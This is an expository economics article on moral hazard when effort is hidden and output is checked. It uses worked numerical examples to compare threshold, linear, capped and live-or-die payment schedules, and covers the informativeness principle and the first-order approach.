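# Paying for checked output when effort is hidden: moral hazard, threshold and linear contracts, and the design of verification

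## Hidden effort and checked output: the basic problem

In contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how agreements shape behaviour, moral hazard is the incentive problem that arises when one party pays another for work and cannot see how much effort goes into it. The principal offers the contract and pays for the work, and the agent does it. The agent finds effort burdensome and chooses privately how much to make, so an agent who will receive the same pay either way has good reason to make less.

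The term "moral hazard" comes from insurance, as Rasmusen notes in *Moral Hazard* (2005), a textbook chapter. A fully insured driver may grow careless, which is why car insurers leave part of a loss with the driver, according to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on the 2016 economics award. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, finds the same problem between an employee and a manager, a lawyer and a client, a doctor and a patient, or a chief executive and a board. He also warns against taking "effort" too literally, since it can stand for anything the principal wants and the agent would rather skimp on, such as the upkeep of a rented building.

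The principal can often observe the result of the work even when the effort is hidden. A buyer, for example, can test software without having watched anyone write it. If the principal can check how good the result is and make payment depend on it, the agent risks losing pay by slacking. How well this works depends on the details of the arrangement, starting with who does what and when.

### The order of events

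The standard model has six steps:

1. The principal offers a contract, and the agent accepts or refuses. The core of the contract is a payment schedule, the rule that fixes what the agent receives after each possible result of the check.
2. The agent chooses how much effort to make, out of the principal's sight.
3. Chance intervenes: bad weather, a faulty part, a problem that turns out harder than anyone expected.
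4. Effort and chance together produce the output, which is whatever the agent delivers.
5. The principal checks the output. A check is any procedure that establishes its quality.
6. The principal pays what the schedule prescribes.

In this model the agent chooses effort before luck is settled. The order matters because an agent who already knew their luck could slack whenever it would make up the difference, a case Rasmusen treats as a separate problem. The model also assumes that both parties are equally informed when they sign, so they agree on the odds and the principal knows the agent's costs and tastes. If the agent had private knowledge before signing, say about their own skill, that would create a different problem, adverse selection.

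The assumption that the principal makes the offer matters less. Rasmusen works through a version with visible effort in which the agent makes the offer. If extra wealth does not change how the agent trades money against effort, the efficient amount of effort is the same and only the split of the gains changes.

Real checks sometimes accept bad output (a false pass) or reject good output (a false fail). For now, though, we assume that the check reveals exactly what the output is worth.

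### A job worth 0, 40 or 80

Suppose a principal hires an agent for a single job. The output will be worth 0, 40 or 80 to the principal. The agent either makes the effort, at a personal cost of 9, or makes none, at no cost. Refusing the contract is worth zero to the agent.

| Value of output | Chance with effort | Chance without effort | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1/7 |
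| 40 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 80 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 |

(The last column is used later.) The expected value of the output is 64 with effort and 16 without. Effort therefore adds 48 and costs 9, so the two parties together are better off by 39 if the agent works. If the principal offered a flat wage, the agent would take it and make no effort. Foreseeing this, the principal would offer nothing and settle for 16.

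To get effort, a payment schedule has to satisfy two conditions. The incentive constraint requires that the agent do at least as well by making the intended effort as by any other choice. The participation constraint requires that the agent do at least as well under the contract as by refusing it. Write w(x) for the payment after output x, u for the agent's utility from money, c for the cost of effort and U for the value of refusing. With only two levels of effort, the constraints in Holmström's lecture become:

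E[u(w(x)) | effort] − c ≥ E[u(w(x)) | no effort]  (incentive)

E[u(w(x)) | effort] − c ≥ U  (participation)

An agent who is risk-neutral cares only about the average amount of money, so u drops out. In the example this gives:

0.1w₀ + 0.2w₄₀ + 0.7w₈₀ − 9 ≥ 0.7w₀ + 0.2w₄₀ + 0.1w₈₀

0.1w₀ + 0.2w₄₀ + 0.7w₈₀ − 9 ≥ 0

The w₄₀ terms cancel in the incentive constraint, and what remains simplifies to w₈₀ − w₀ ≥ 15. So the agent works if the best result pays at least 15 more than the worst, and the payment for the middle result has no bearing on the choice. (At a gap of exactly 15 the agent is indifferent. The usual convention is that an indifferent agent does what the principal wants.)

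Many payment schedules meet both conditions. One is a threshold payment, which pays a fixed sum if checked output reaches a set level and nothing extra otherwise, such as 20 for an output of 80. Another is a linear payment, which pays a fixed share of the value of checked output, sometimes on top of a base wage. A share of one quarter pays 0, 10 or 20, depending on output. Both schedules get the agent to work. The agent expects 14 under the threshold payment and 16 under the linear payment, which leaves 5 or 7 after the effort cost of 9. The agent's rent is the surplus beyond the cost of effort and the value of refusing.

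### What the principal can verify

Someone who hires a roofer could check the output by hosing down the finished roof and looking for leaks. They could inspect the effort by watching the roofer work all week. Or they could check the roofer's report about the output, by asking whether the roof is sound and testing the answer only when it seems doubtful. These three methods lead to quite different contracts.

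Inspecting effort directly can eliminate moral hazard. In *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), Holmström points out that a principal who can monitor the agent completely can use a "forcing contract", which penalises anything other than the agreed behaviour. He adds that full observation is generally impossible or prohibitively expensive, which is why principals rely on imperfect evidence about effort, including output.

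Reports matter when only the agent sees the output, as when a borrower knows a firm's earnings and the lender does not. Hart and Holmström (1986), in *The Theory of Contracts*, therefore distinguish "hidden information" from "hidden action", though they show that the same formal model can cover both.

A principal who can see the quality of the output may still be unable to contract on it. Stole's *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts* (1993) calls a variable verifiable when the parties can write enforceable contracts on it. In practice, they must be able to prove it to a court or some other enforcer, which is a stronger requirement than being able to observe it. In Rasmusen's example, a client promises a barber $50 if the haircut is especially good and $10 otherwise. Both can see the haircut and may even agree on its quality, but no court can enforce the deal. The client can therefore pay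 $10 regardless, and a barber who expects this has no reason to take extra care. Effort can also be observable but unverifiable. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), written to explain that year's economics prize, notes that a principal might watch the agent's action and still be unable to describe it in advance or prove it afterwards.

In theory, parties can sometimes contract on a fact that they both know but no court does. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, describes a scheme that Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole proposed for this. For example, a coal mine's manager and its customer, a power plant, may both know the mine's production cost. The contract has the manager announce the cost, and the plant can accept the figure or challenge it by naming a lower one. If the plant challenges, the manager pays a large fine to a third party and is offered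 the chance to supply coal at a price halfway between the two figures. A manager who had told the truth would lose money at that price and would refuse, and the plant would then pay a fine for a false challenge. A manager who agrees to supply has revealed the lie, and the plant collects the manager's fine. Rational parties would therefore tell the truth from the start. Hart knows of no case where anyone has used such a scheme, and takes this as a sign that real parties are not fully rational. So it seems reasonable to treat verifiability as a real limit on what a contract can do.

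### Why a perfect check does not reveal effort

If output depended on effort alone, checking output would be as good as watching the agent, because the principal could infer effort from output. Rasmusen shows that hidden effort would then be no obstacle, since a contract that pays only for the output that proper effort produces would get proper effort.

When chance also affects output, the principal can no longer infer effort from it. Harris and Raviv (1979) describe a principal who sees the joint effect of the agent's decision and of unknown circumstances, but neither of them separately. In the example, an output of 80 might come from an agent who worked, or from one who did nothing and got lucky. An output of 0 might come from an agent who worked but was unlucky. A more accurate check would not help, because the check already measures output perfectly, and output alone does not show whether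 the agent worked.

There is an exception when an agent who behaves could never produce some result. In Rasmusen's example, a Broadway producer may embezzle the investors' money. A successful show brings in 500 if the producer is honest and 100 if not, while a flop loses 100 either way. Revenue of 100 therefore proves embezzlement. The investors can threaten the producer with ruin after that result and pay a flat wage after any other, so an honest producer bears no risk. The producer earns more when the show loses 100 than when it makes 100, because only the second result proves embezzlement. In the running example, all three results can occur with or without effort, so this kind of contract is not available.

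What the results do offer is evidence, and the likelihood ratio measures its strength: how much more probable a result is when the agent works than when the agent shirks. For an output of 80 the ratio is 0.7/0.1, or 7. For 40 it is 1, and for 0 it is 1/7. Someone who began by thinking effort and shirking equally likely would put the probability of effort at 7/8 after seeing 80, at 1/8 after seeing 0, and still at one half after seeing 40. (Some authors, Hart and Holmström among them, put the ratio the other way up, so that high values point to shirking.)

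Higher output is better evidence of effort in this example, but not in every case. Stole gives a case with three possible outputs, from lowest to highest, whose probabilities are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 with high effort and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 with low effort. The likelihood ratios of high to low effort are 0.8, 0.25 and 5. The middle output is therefore the strongest evidence of low effort, and a principal who wants high effort should pay less for it than for the lowest output.

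The likelihood ratio matters because of its effect on the agent's incentives before the agent acts. The principal doesn't need it as evidence afterwards, having designed the contract so that the agent would work and knowing that it succeeds. By the time the output arrives there is, as Holmström says, "nothing to infer". Promising one extra unit of money after an output of 80 raises the agent's expected pay by 0.7 from working and by only 0.1 from shirking. Promising it after an output of 40 raises both by 0.2, so incentives don't change. Promising it after an output of 0 raises expected pay more from shirking than from working.

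The agent also has to believe that the principal will check the output and pay by results, because otherwise the agent has no reason to work. Once the agent has made the effort, the principal may be tempted to do neither, since they can no longer change what the agent did. The principal's ability to bind itself in advance to a policy of checking is called commitment.

### Where the theory came from

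Robert Wilson, Michael Spence, Richard Zeckhauser and Stephen Ross published early models between 1969 and 1973. They wrote output as a function of the agent's action and a random state of the world, and mostly studied special cases in which hidden effort does no harm. James Mirrlees instead modeled the agent as in effect choosing between probability distributions over output, as in the table above. Economists had commonly simplified the problem by replacing the agent's whole decision with the calculus condition for a maximum. Mirrlees (1999), in *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour*, written in 1975, showed that this does not always lead to the right contract.

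Holmström (1979) built on this formulation and asked when further information about the agent's action would improve a contract based on the outcome alone. Shavell (1979), in *Risk Sharing and Incentives in the Principal and Agent Relationship*, took up much the same question. Grossman and Hart (1983), in *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*, avoided the faulty shortcut by first finding the cheapest payment schedule that induces each possible action and then comparing the actions. Mirrlees shared the Nobel economics prize in 1996, and Hart and Holmström shared it in 2016, Hart mainly for later work on incomplete contracts.

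### How the problem could vanish

If the contract could specify effort itself, the principal would pay 9 for effort and nothing otherwise. The agent would just break even, and the principal would keep 64 − 9 = 55. Economists call this outcome the first best and measure other contracts against it. Without effort the principal gets 16, so effort can add at most 55 − 16 = 39 to what the principal keeps. The shape of the payment schedule would also hardly matter. In Rasmusen's worked example with visible effort, a threshold payment and a linear payment get the same effort for the same wage.

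Even without seeing effort, the principal can sometimes reach 55 by selling the project to the agent. The agent pays 55 up front and keeps the full value of the output. With effort the agent expects 64 − 9 − 55 = 0, and without it 16 − 55 = −39. The agent therefore works, because every gain from effort goes to the agent. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences calls this a franchise contract and notes that the fee can divide the gains in any way the parties like. At a price of 40, the agent would still work and would come out 15 ahead. If the agent can sell the output elsewhere, nobody needs to check it. If only the principal can use it, the principal still has to check it and pay the agent its full value.

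There are two obstacles to selling the project to the agent. First, an agent who buys it for 55 and works hard still has a one in ten chance that it turns out worthless, and a risk-averse agent, who prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average, will want compensation for that risk. Second, many agents do not have 55 to pay, or have limited liability, a floor on payments (usually zero) that stops the principal from fining them. Rasmusen remarks that these are the reasons producers go to investors.

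## What hidden effort costs even when the check is perfect

A principal who cannot sell the project to the agent has to motivate effort by making pay vary with output, which usually costs more than paying for effort directly. The extra cost depends on why the sale is impossible. A risk-averse agent wants compensation for uncertain pay, while an agent with no money to lose collects a rent.

### Compensation for risk

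Suppose the agent in the running example gets utility equal to the square root of pay, so pay of 49 gives 7 units and pay of 4 gives 2. Working now lowers the agent's utility by 3 units, and refusing the contract gives 2.5. For the moment, the check shows only whether the job is worth 80 (a pass) or less (a fail). The job passes with probability 0.7 if the agent works and 0.1 if the agent shirks.

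If the contract could specify effort, the principal would pay a flat sum worth 3 + 2.5 = 5.5 units of utility, which is 5.5² = 30.25 in money. When effort is hidden, working raises the chance of a pass by only 0.6, so a pass must be worth at least 3/0.6 = 5 more units to the agent than a fail. Average utility must still be 5.5. The cheapest contract that meets both conditions gives the agent 7 units after a pass and 2 after a fail, which means paying 49 for a pass and 4 for a fail. Average pay is then 0.7 × 49 + 0.3 × 4 = 35.5.

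The principal pays 5.25 more than before, and the agent is no better off, because the extra money only makes up for the risk. With square-root utility, this premium equals the variance of the agent's utility:

p_work(1 − p_work) × (c/(p_work − p_shirk))²

Here p_work and p_shirk are the chances of passing with and without effort, and c is the cost of effort. The premium grows quickly as the check becomes a worse guide to effort. If a shirking agent passed with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1, the premium would be 7.56. Laffont and Martimort (2001) derive a similar formula in *The Theory of Incentives I* and conclude that when output is a poor indicator of effort, the principal will more often do best to pay a fixed wage and accept low effort.

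When there are more than two possible results, the principal needs a rule for what to pay after each one. Mirrlees and Holmström derived it from the condition that no small change to the pay schedule would save money. Suppose a result has probability f_work if the agent works and f_shirk if not. Raising the agent's utility after that result by one small unit costs the principal 1/u′(w), where w is the pay for that result and u′(w) is the extra utility per unit of extra pay. If the agent works, the principal pays this with probability f_work, so the expected cost is f_work/u′(w).

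In return, the contract becomes more attractive by f_work units, which allows the principal to pay less elsewhere. Call the saving per unit λ. The advantage of working over shirking also grows by f_work − f_shirk units, and μ is the saving per unit from that. In the cheapest schedule the cost and the savings balance:

f_work/u′(w) = λf_work + μ(f_work − f_shirk)

Dividing by f_work gives the pay condition:

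1/u′(w) = λ + μ(1 − f_shirk/f_work)

Mathematically, λ and μ are the Lagrange multipliers, or shadow prices, of the participation and incentive constraints. Each is the rate at which average pay would rise if its constraint became stricter. In the example, 1/u′(w) is twice the square root of pay, or 14 after a pass and 4 after a fail. The bracket is 6/7 after a pass and −2 after a fail. Solving the two equations gives λ = 11 and μ = 3.5. (Laffont and Martimort use the two letters the other way round.)

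### Pay follows the evidence

In the pay condition, pay depends on the result only through f_shirk/f_work, the inverse of the likelihood ratio, and not through the output's value. If a result is equally likely with and without effort, the bracket is zero and λ alone determines the pay. The agent gets more than this after results that effort makes more likely, and less after results that effort makes less likely.

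Now let the check report the exact value of the output, as it did in the first section. The pay condition then gives the following schedule:

| Value of output | 1 − f_shirk/f_work | Utility from pay | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 1.125 | 1.27 |
| 40 | 0 | 5.5 | 30.25 |
| 80 | 6/7 | 6.125 | 37.52 |

Output rises by 40 at each step, but pay rises by about 29 at the first step and about 7 at the second. The first raise is larger because low pay after an output of 0 is a cheap way to deter shirking. It deters shirking as well as an equally large bonus for an output of 80 would, but an agent who works receives it only one time in ten.

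Pay rises with output only if the likelihood ratio does. The assumption that the ratio rises with output is called the monotone likelihood ratio property. It fails in Stole's example from the first section, where the agent is paid least for the middle output. An agent who could secretly destroy output would then gain by turning a middle result into the worst one.

The link between pay and evidence also depends on the agent choosing only how hard to work. Georgiadis, Ravid and Szentes (2024), in *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems*, let the agent choose any probability distribution over outputs, with better distributions requiring more effort. If a worse output paid more than a better one, the agent could make the worse one likelier and save effort. So pay has to rise with output, and the agent's marginal costs determine by how much. Georgiadis and colleagues conclude that informativeness plays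 no role in their model. The standard pay condition seems best suited to jobs where the agent controls overall effort but cannot adjust the odds of each result.

### The rent of an agent with nothing to lose

The risk-neutral agent of the first section, whose effort costs 9 in money and whose refusal is worth zero, does not need extra pay for bearing risk. But if pay cannot fall below zero, the principal cannot punish failure, so all the incentive has to come from a reward for success.

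Let the reward for a pass be b, with nothing for a fail. The agent works if (p_work − p_shirk)b is at least c, so the smallest sufficient reward is c/(p_work − p_shirk), which is 9/0.6 = 15. The agent expects to receive p_work × b = 10.5. Subtracting the cost of effort leaves the rent:

rent = c × p_shirk/(p_work − p_shirk) = 9 × 0.1/0.6 = 1.5

A shirking agent would expect to collect the same amount, 0.1 × 15. An agent can always accept the contract and shirk, so working must pay at least as much as shirking. If a shirking agent could never pass, the rent would be zero. Labour economists call pay that includes such a rent an efficiency wage. The schedules in the first section left the agent 5 or 7 because they were more generous than necessary. (The section on threshold payments explains why rewarding only the output of 80 is cheapest.)

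Laffont and Martimort show that each unit of money the agent can forfeit after a failure reduces the rent by one unit, until it disappears. In the example, a forfeit of 1.5 is enough. The principal pays 13.5 after a pass and takes 1.5 after a fail, which keeps the gap at 15 and lowers average pay to 9. A deposit of 1.5 from a risk-neutral agent therefore gives the principal as much as selling the agent the project outright for 55.

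### Why the principal settles for less effort

The rent is only a transfer from the principal to the agent. The harm comes when the principal asks for less effort to avoid paying it.

In the running example, effort adds 48 to expected output and costs the principal 10.5, so the principal still wants it. If the results were worth a fifth as much (0, 8 or 16), effort would add only 9.6. That is still more than its true cost of 9, so the parties together would be better off if the agent worked. But the principal would have to pay 10.5 to gain 9.6, so the principal offers no reward and gets no effort.

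Risk has the same effect. The risk-averse agent would accept a flat 6.25 for doing nothing, so inducing effort raises average pay by 24 if effort is contractible and by 29.25 if it is hidden. When effort is hidden, the principal will forgo it if it adds between 24 and 29.25 in expected value, even though it would be worth paying for if it were contractible.

When effort is a matter of degree, the principal usually asks for somewhat less of it instead of giving it up altogether. Laffont and Martimort treat a case in which the agent chooses the probability of success e directly, at a cost ψ(e), and cannot receive less than zero. If success adds S to the value of the output, efficient effort satisfies S = ψ′(e). The principal instead chooses the effort at which

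S = ψ′(e) + eψ″(e)

The last term is the cost of extra rent. To get slightly more effort, the principal has to raise the reward for every success, including those the agent would have achieved anyway. For example, if S = 80 and effort costs 50e², the efficient probability of success is 0.8, but the principal maximizes profit at 0.4. The reward is then 40, the principal keeps 16 on average, and the agent gets a rent of 8. To reach 0.8, the principal would have to offer a reward of the full 80 and would keep nothing.

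Holmström's 1979 paper gives a comparable example, in which a risk-averse repairman's effort determines how long a machine is expected to run. For one weighting of the two parties' interests, the efficient effort is 1 and the repairman should get a flat wage. When effort is hidden, the best contract pays him more the longer the machine runs, and he exerts an effort of only 1/2.

Balmaceda, Balseiro and colleagues (2010), in *The cost of moral hazard and limited liability in the principal-agent problem*, calculate how large the loss from limited liability can be. They assume that the agent is risk-neutral, that the monotone likelihood ratio property holds, and that more effort never lowers total surplus. With *n* levels of effort, the efficient surplus can then be up to *n* times the actual surplus. With two levels, at most half of the efficient surplus is lost.

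Suppose there are also only two results, neither worth less than zero. The principal turns down efficient effort only if the surplus it would add is smaller than the rent. When effort is efficient, the reward of c/(p_work − p_shirk) is no larger than the extra value of a success. The rent is p_shirk times the reward, so it is no larger than what the project yields without effort. The effort turned down would therefore have added less than that yield, and could at most have doubled the surplus. Doubling is the worst case, and typical losses may be much smaller. In the scaled-down job above, the surplus is 3.2 when it could have been 3.8.

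Laffont and Martimort show that with three levels of effort, hidden effort can also lead the principal to ask for too much. Suppose that idleness, moderate effort and high effort succeed with probability 0, 0.4 and 1, and reduce the agent's utility by 0, 1 and 2 units. The agent's utility from pay is again its square root, refusing the contract gives the agent zero utility, and success is worth 4.5 to the principal. If effort were contractible, the principal would pay 1 for moderate effort and keep 0.8 on average, against 0.5 from paying 4 for high effort. But when effort is hidden, no contract can produce moderate effort. The agent will only make a moderate effort if the reward for success is worth at least 1/0.4 = 2.5 units of utility, and with a reward that large the agent prefers high effort. The principal therefore pays for high effort.

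### Which signals are worth using

In the risk-averse example, the principal paid 35.5 on average when the check reported only pass or fail. The three-level schedule in the table costs 32.44. The saving of about 3 comes from distinguishing an output of 0 from one of 40. The first contract treated them alike, although 0 is much stronger evidence of shirking.

This is a case of the informativeness principle, which Holmström and Shavell established in 1979. According to the principle, an additional signal is worth using if it carries information about effort that output does not. Holmström calls a signal y uninformative if the joint probability of output x and signal y, given effort a, splits into two factors:

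f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x, a)

Only the second factor depends on effort, and it does not involve y, so output is a sufficient statistic for effort. Once the principal knows the output, the signal adds no information about effort.

Making pay depend on a coin toss adds risk without adding any incentive, so a sure payment that gives the agent the same utility is cheaper. With an informative signal, the principal can start from the best contract that ignores it, then pay slightly more when the signal suggests work and slightly less when it suggests shirking. If the change is small enough, the improvement in incentives outweighs the added risk, however noisy the signal is.

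Holmström's repairman example illustrates such a signal. Suppose the machine can also fail because of a part outside the repairman's control, and the principal can find out which part broke. For the same running time, the best contract pays the repairman more if that part caused the failure. Knowing the cause also makes any given level of effort cheaper to obtain.

The principle applies only if the signal is verifiable and either free or worth more than it costs to collect. It does not show how much a signal is worth. The contract must also be able to use the signal in any way the principal likes. Holmström notes that an informative signal may be worthless if the parties have restricted themselves to, say, linear payments.

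Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2017), in *The Value of Performance Signals Under Contracting Constraints*, show that a signal also has no value when limits on pay, such as a floor, prevent the principal from acting on it. In the limited-liability example, the agent receives 15 for an output of 80 and nothing otherwise. Distinguishing an output of 0 from one of 40 saved about 3 with the risk-averse agent, but here it saves nothing because pay is already zero after both. A signal that helps to interpret an output of 80 would still be useful. Suppose a second, independent test comes out well with probability 0.9 if the agent worked and 0.5 if not. Paying only when the output is 80 and this test comes out well cuts the rent from 1.5 to about 0.8. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2026) again find that some informative signals go unused when such constraints, rather than the usual trade-off between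 risk and incentives, shape the contract.

Effort must also leave the agent's attitude to risk unchanged. Otherwise, even pure noise can be valuable. Xia (2025), in *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems*, recounts an example by Frøystein Gjesdal in which the agent's risk aversion depends on the action taken, and paying by lottery makes both parties better off even though the principal has no information at all.

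The principle also doesn't help a principal choose between two measures of performance when neither contains the other. Xia shows when one measure is at least as cheap as another for every possible effort cost and target. For a risk-neutral agent whose pay cannot be negative, this holds exactly when payments based on the first measure can create every pattern of incentives that payments based on the second can. In many pairs, neither measure can reproduce all the incentives of the other, so which one is better depends on the job.

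### The first-order approach

Holmström's proof also relies on the first-order approach, a calculus shortcut that Mirrlees had criticised. When the agent can choose any level of effort, there are infinitely many incentive constraints, one for each alternative to the intended effort. The first-order approach replaces them with the single condition that the derivative of the agent's expected utility with respect to effort is zero at the intended effort. The pay condition keeps its form, except that 1 − f_shirk/f_work becomes f_a/f, the proportional rate at which a result becomes more likely as effort increases.

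A zero derivative rules out small deviations but not large ones. The agent may prefer the intended effort to slightly less effort, but still prefer no effort at all. Holmström acknowledged this gap in a footnote, where he said he had to assume that the agent's best choice was unique and left open when that is true. Laffont and Martimort point out that the right contract may not even be among the solutions the shortcut produces.

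The shortcut is safe if the agent's expected utility has a single peak. William Rogerson proved in 1985 that two conditions together guarantee this, correcting a circular argument by Mirrlees. The first, the monotone likelihood ratio property, ensures that pay rises with output. The second is that the probability of output falling below any given level declines with effort at a diminishing rate. Each extra unit of effort then reduces the risk of low pay by less than the last and is at least as burdensome, so the agent's expected utility has only one peak.

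Diminishing returns of this kind are a strong assumption. If output is effort plus random noise, the assumption requires the density of the noise to increase over its whole range, which rules out the bell curve. Research and marketing may also have increasing returns over some range, since a moderate effort to discover a drug may be barely more likely to succeed than a small one. Ian Jewitt showed in 1988 that the condition on output can be weaker if the agent's utility function meets further conditions. Where the ordinary shortcut fails, a modified version may still work. *Local Incentive Compatibility in Moral Hazard Problems* presents one that gives the right answer to Mirrlees's original counterexample.

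More recent work suggests that the shortcut is safer than these conditions imply. Azevedo and Wolff (2025), in *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard*, study an agent with limited liability. In one of their examples, output is normally distributed with a standard deviation of $50,000, and the agent has logarithmic utility and $50,000 of initial wealth. If the agent's reservation wage, the wage equivalent of refusing the contract, is as low as −$1,000, the principal's best contract pays nothing until output is quite high. The agent is then tempted to make no effort, and the first-order approach misses this. The approach works at every positive reservation wage they illustrate, up to $50,000. To attract an agent with better alternatives, the principal has to start paying at lower outputs, which makes it less tempting to make no effort.

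Their theorem extends this to any case where the agent's value of refusing the contract is high enough, given enough risk aversion and a condition on how effort affects the chance of very low outputs. The normal, Poisson and binomial distributions satisfy the condition, but some heavier-tailed distributions do not. The failures therefore seem most relevant to agents with poor alternatives, who are also the ones to whom a principal can offer the harshest contracts.

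### Signals when the tempting alternative is far away

Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2019), in *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach*, examine how much of the informativeness principle still holds when the first-order approach fails. They object that the original principle considers only whether a signal can distinguish the intended effort from a slightly different one. Such a signal may be useless if the agent is mainly tempted by some other level of effort.

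They describe an agent who can invest in a sound project, shirk, or spend the firm's money on a "pie-in-the-sky" project of personal interest. Hours in the office are evidence of whether the agent is shirking, but an agent pursuing the pet project is in the office too. If the pet project is the real temptation, tying pay to hours achieves nothing. A targeted audit of where the money went would help with both temptations.

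They therefore propose a stricter requirement, global informativeness. For every alternative to the intended action, the signal must provide some evidence, beyond output, about which of the two the agent chose. Even this is not always enough to make the signal useful in a contract. In their counterexample, the agent has two ways to shirk that take the same effort, and the signal is either 0 or 1. When the agent works, both values are equally likely. After high output, a 1 is evidence against the first way of shirking and a 0 is evidence against the second. Paying more for a 1 makes the first way less attractive but the second more attractive by the same amount, so the cheapest contract ignores the signal.

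The counterexample depends on an exact balance between the two temptations, and almost any small change in the probabilities or effort costs would break it. Chaigneau and colleagues prove that when hidden effort makes the intended action more costly to obtain, a globally informative signal has value for all parameters except a set of measure zero. They also prove that the requirement of global informativeness cannot be weakened without restricting the agent's preferences. If a signal provides no evidence about one of the alternatives, that alternative is the one that matters in a range of cases, and in those cases the signal is worthless.

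## Threshold payments: a fixed sum for passing

In the running example, the agent is risk-neutral and cannot be paid less than zero. The cheapest contract for the principal is a threshold payment, which gives the agent 15 for an output of 80 and nothing for anything less. Graded scales, shares of output and lower thresholds all cost more, because a unit of pay motivates much more effort after some results than after others.

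### Paying only for the best evidence

Suppose the principal raises the payment for one result until a working agent expects one more unit of pay. A shirking agent then expects f_shirk/f_work more, so the gap in expected pay between working and shirking grows by 1 − f_shirk/f_work, the bracket in the pay condition. This is positive only for an output of 80, where it equals 6/7. To create a gap of 9, enough to cover the cost of effort, the principal must pay a working agent 9/(6/7) = 10.5 on average.

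The same reasoning gives a lower bound for any job. Let L be the highest likelihood ratio among the possible results, and c the cost of effort. Then

average pay ≥ c × L/(L − 1)

rent ≥ c/(L − 1)

With L = 7 and c = 9, the bounds are 10.5 and 1.5. The principal reaches them by paying only for the result with the highest ratio. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014) prove in *The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability* that every cheapest contract pays this way. The participation constraint is met automatically, because an agent who accepts and shirks is never worse off than one who refuses.

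A lower bar wastes money here. If the principal pays for any job worth at least 40, the reward still has to be 15, because an output of 40 is equally likely with and without effort. But an agent who works now passes nine times in ten, so average pay rises to 13.5 and the rent rises from 1.5 to 4.5.

This argument, taken literally, leads to extreme contracts. If the principal could grade output more finely, it would pay only for the very best grade, and pay more for it because it is rarer. Chaigneau and colleagues note that when output is continuous, there may be no cheapest contract, because the principal can always improve on a contract by paying a larger reward for a narrower range of results. In practice, something limits the size of the reward.

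### A cap on payments

Cetemen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Midterm Review*, study an employer who can pay at most a fixed amount M. Their examples are public bodies with compressed pay scales, nonprofits, and professions where the main prize is tenure or a partnership. Under this cap, the employer can no longer reserve the whole reward for one very rare result, but a single threshold is still enough.

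To see why, take any schedule w with payments between 0 and M. Compare it with a threshold schedule t that pays M at or above a bar and nothing below it. Set the bar so that a working agent expects the same average pay from both. Let r(x) = f_shirk(x)/f_work(x), which falls as output rises if the monotone likelihood ratio property holds, and let r* be its value at the bar. The difference in a shirking agent's average pay is then

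E[w | shirk] − E[t | shirk] = Σ (w(x) − t(x)) × (r(x) − r*) × f_work(x)

Subtracting r* makes no difference to the sum, because the two schedules pay a working agent the same on average. Above the bar, t already pays the maximum, so w − t is zero or negative, and r − r* is negative too. Below the bar, t pays nothing, so both factors are zero or positive. No term in the sum is negative, which means that a shirking agent never does better under the threshold schedule. It costs the principal the same as w and motivates effort at least as well. (Statisticians know this argument as the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which shows that the best test between two hypotheses has a single cutoff in the likelihood ratio.)

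Cetemen and colleagues assume continuous output. With a few discrete results, the principal may also have to pay a partial reward for a result exactly at the threshold. For example, the second test from the previous section comes out well with probability 0.9 after effort and 0.5 without it. With no cap, the principal would pay about 15.5 for an output of 80 that also does well on this test, and average pay would be 9.8. A cap of 15.2 makes that reward slightly too small to induce effort, so the principal also has to pay 9.2 for an output of 80 that does badly on the test, and average pay rises to 10.2. With a cap of 15, the principal has to pay 15 for every output of 80, which makes the test useless.

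In the running example, no payment schedule can induce effort if payments are capped below 15, even though the principal would willingly spend more. The incentive constraint requires the payments for 80 and for 0 to differ by 15, which is impossible if, for example, no payment can exceed 14 or fall below zero.

The normal distribution shows what happens when the cap rises. Suppose effort raises average output by one standard deviation, and the principal always chooses the cheapest bar that induces effort:

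| Cap, as a multiple of the cost of effort | Chance of passing with effort | Chance of passing without effort | Rent, as a multiple of the cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.61 | 69% | 31% | 0.81 |
| 10 | 11% | 1.4% | 0.14 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.05% | 0.05 |

No payment schedule can induce effort if the cap on pay is below 2.61 times the cost of effort. If the cap is exactly 2.61 times that cost, the bar has to be halfway between the average outputs of a working and a shirking agent, where effort makes the most difference to the chance of passing. Average pay is then 1.81 times the cost of effort, so the principal wants the effort only if it adds at least that much value. With any higher cap, two bars give just enough incentive, and the harder one is cheaper because the principal pays out less often.

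As the cap grows, the rent shrinks towards zero and the principal's payoff approaches the first best. This requires very high output to be almost conclusive evidence of effort, as it is with a normal distribution. In the running example the likelihood ratio never exceeds 7, so the principal gains nothing by raising the cap above 15.

### Live or die, and debt

The cap may also depend on the output. Innes (1990), in *Limited liability and incentive contracting with ex-ante action choices*, considers a risk-neutral entrepreneur who raises money from an investor. The entrepreneur can't lose more than the project produces, and the investor can't be made to add to what it produces, so the entrepreneur's payment must lie between zero and the value of the output.

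Suppose the entrepreneur's project is the job in the running example, and the investor must receive 8 on average. Here are three ways to arrange this, with the entrepreneur's payment after each result:

| Value of output | Live-or-die contract | Debt | Seven-eighths share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 0 | 31.1 | 35 |
| 80 | 80 | 71.1 | 70 |
| Highest cost at which the entrepreneur makes the effort | 48 | 42.7 | 42 |

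Under the first contract, which Innes calls "live-or-die", the entrepreneur gets nothing if output is below a bar and the entire output if it is above. This gives the strongest incentive because it puts as much of the reward as possible where the likelihood ratio is highest. In this example it induces effort at any cost up to 48, the full amount that effort adds to the value of the output.

The live-or-die contract also gives both parties reasons to cheat. The investor receives 40 if the output is worth 40, and nothing if it is worth 80. An entrepreneur with an output of 40 could secretly borrow another 40, present the total as an output of 80, and be left with 40 instead of nothing after repaying the loan. An investor who expects an output of 80 would gain by sabotaging half of it.

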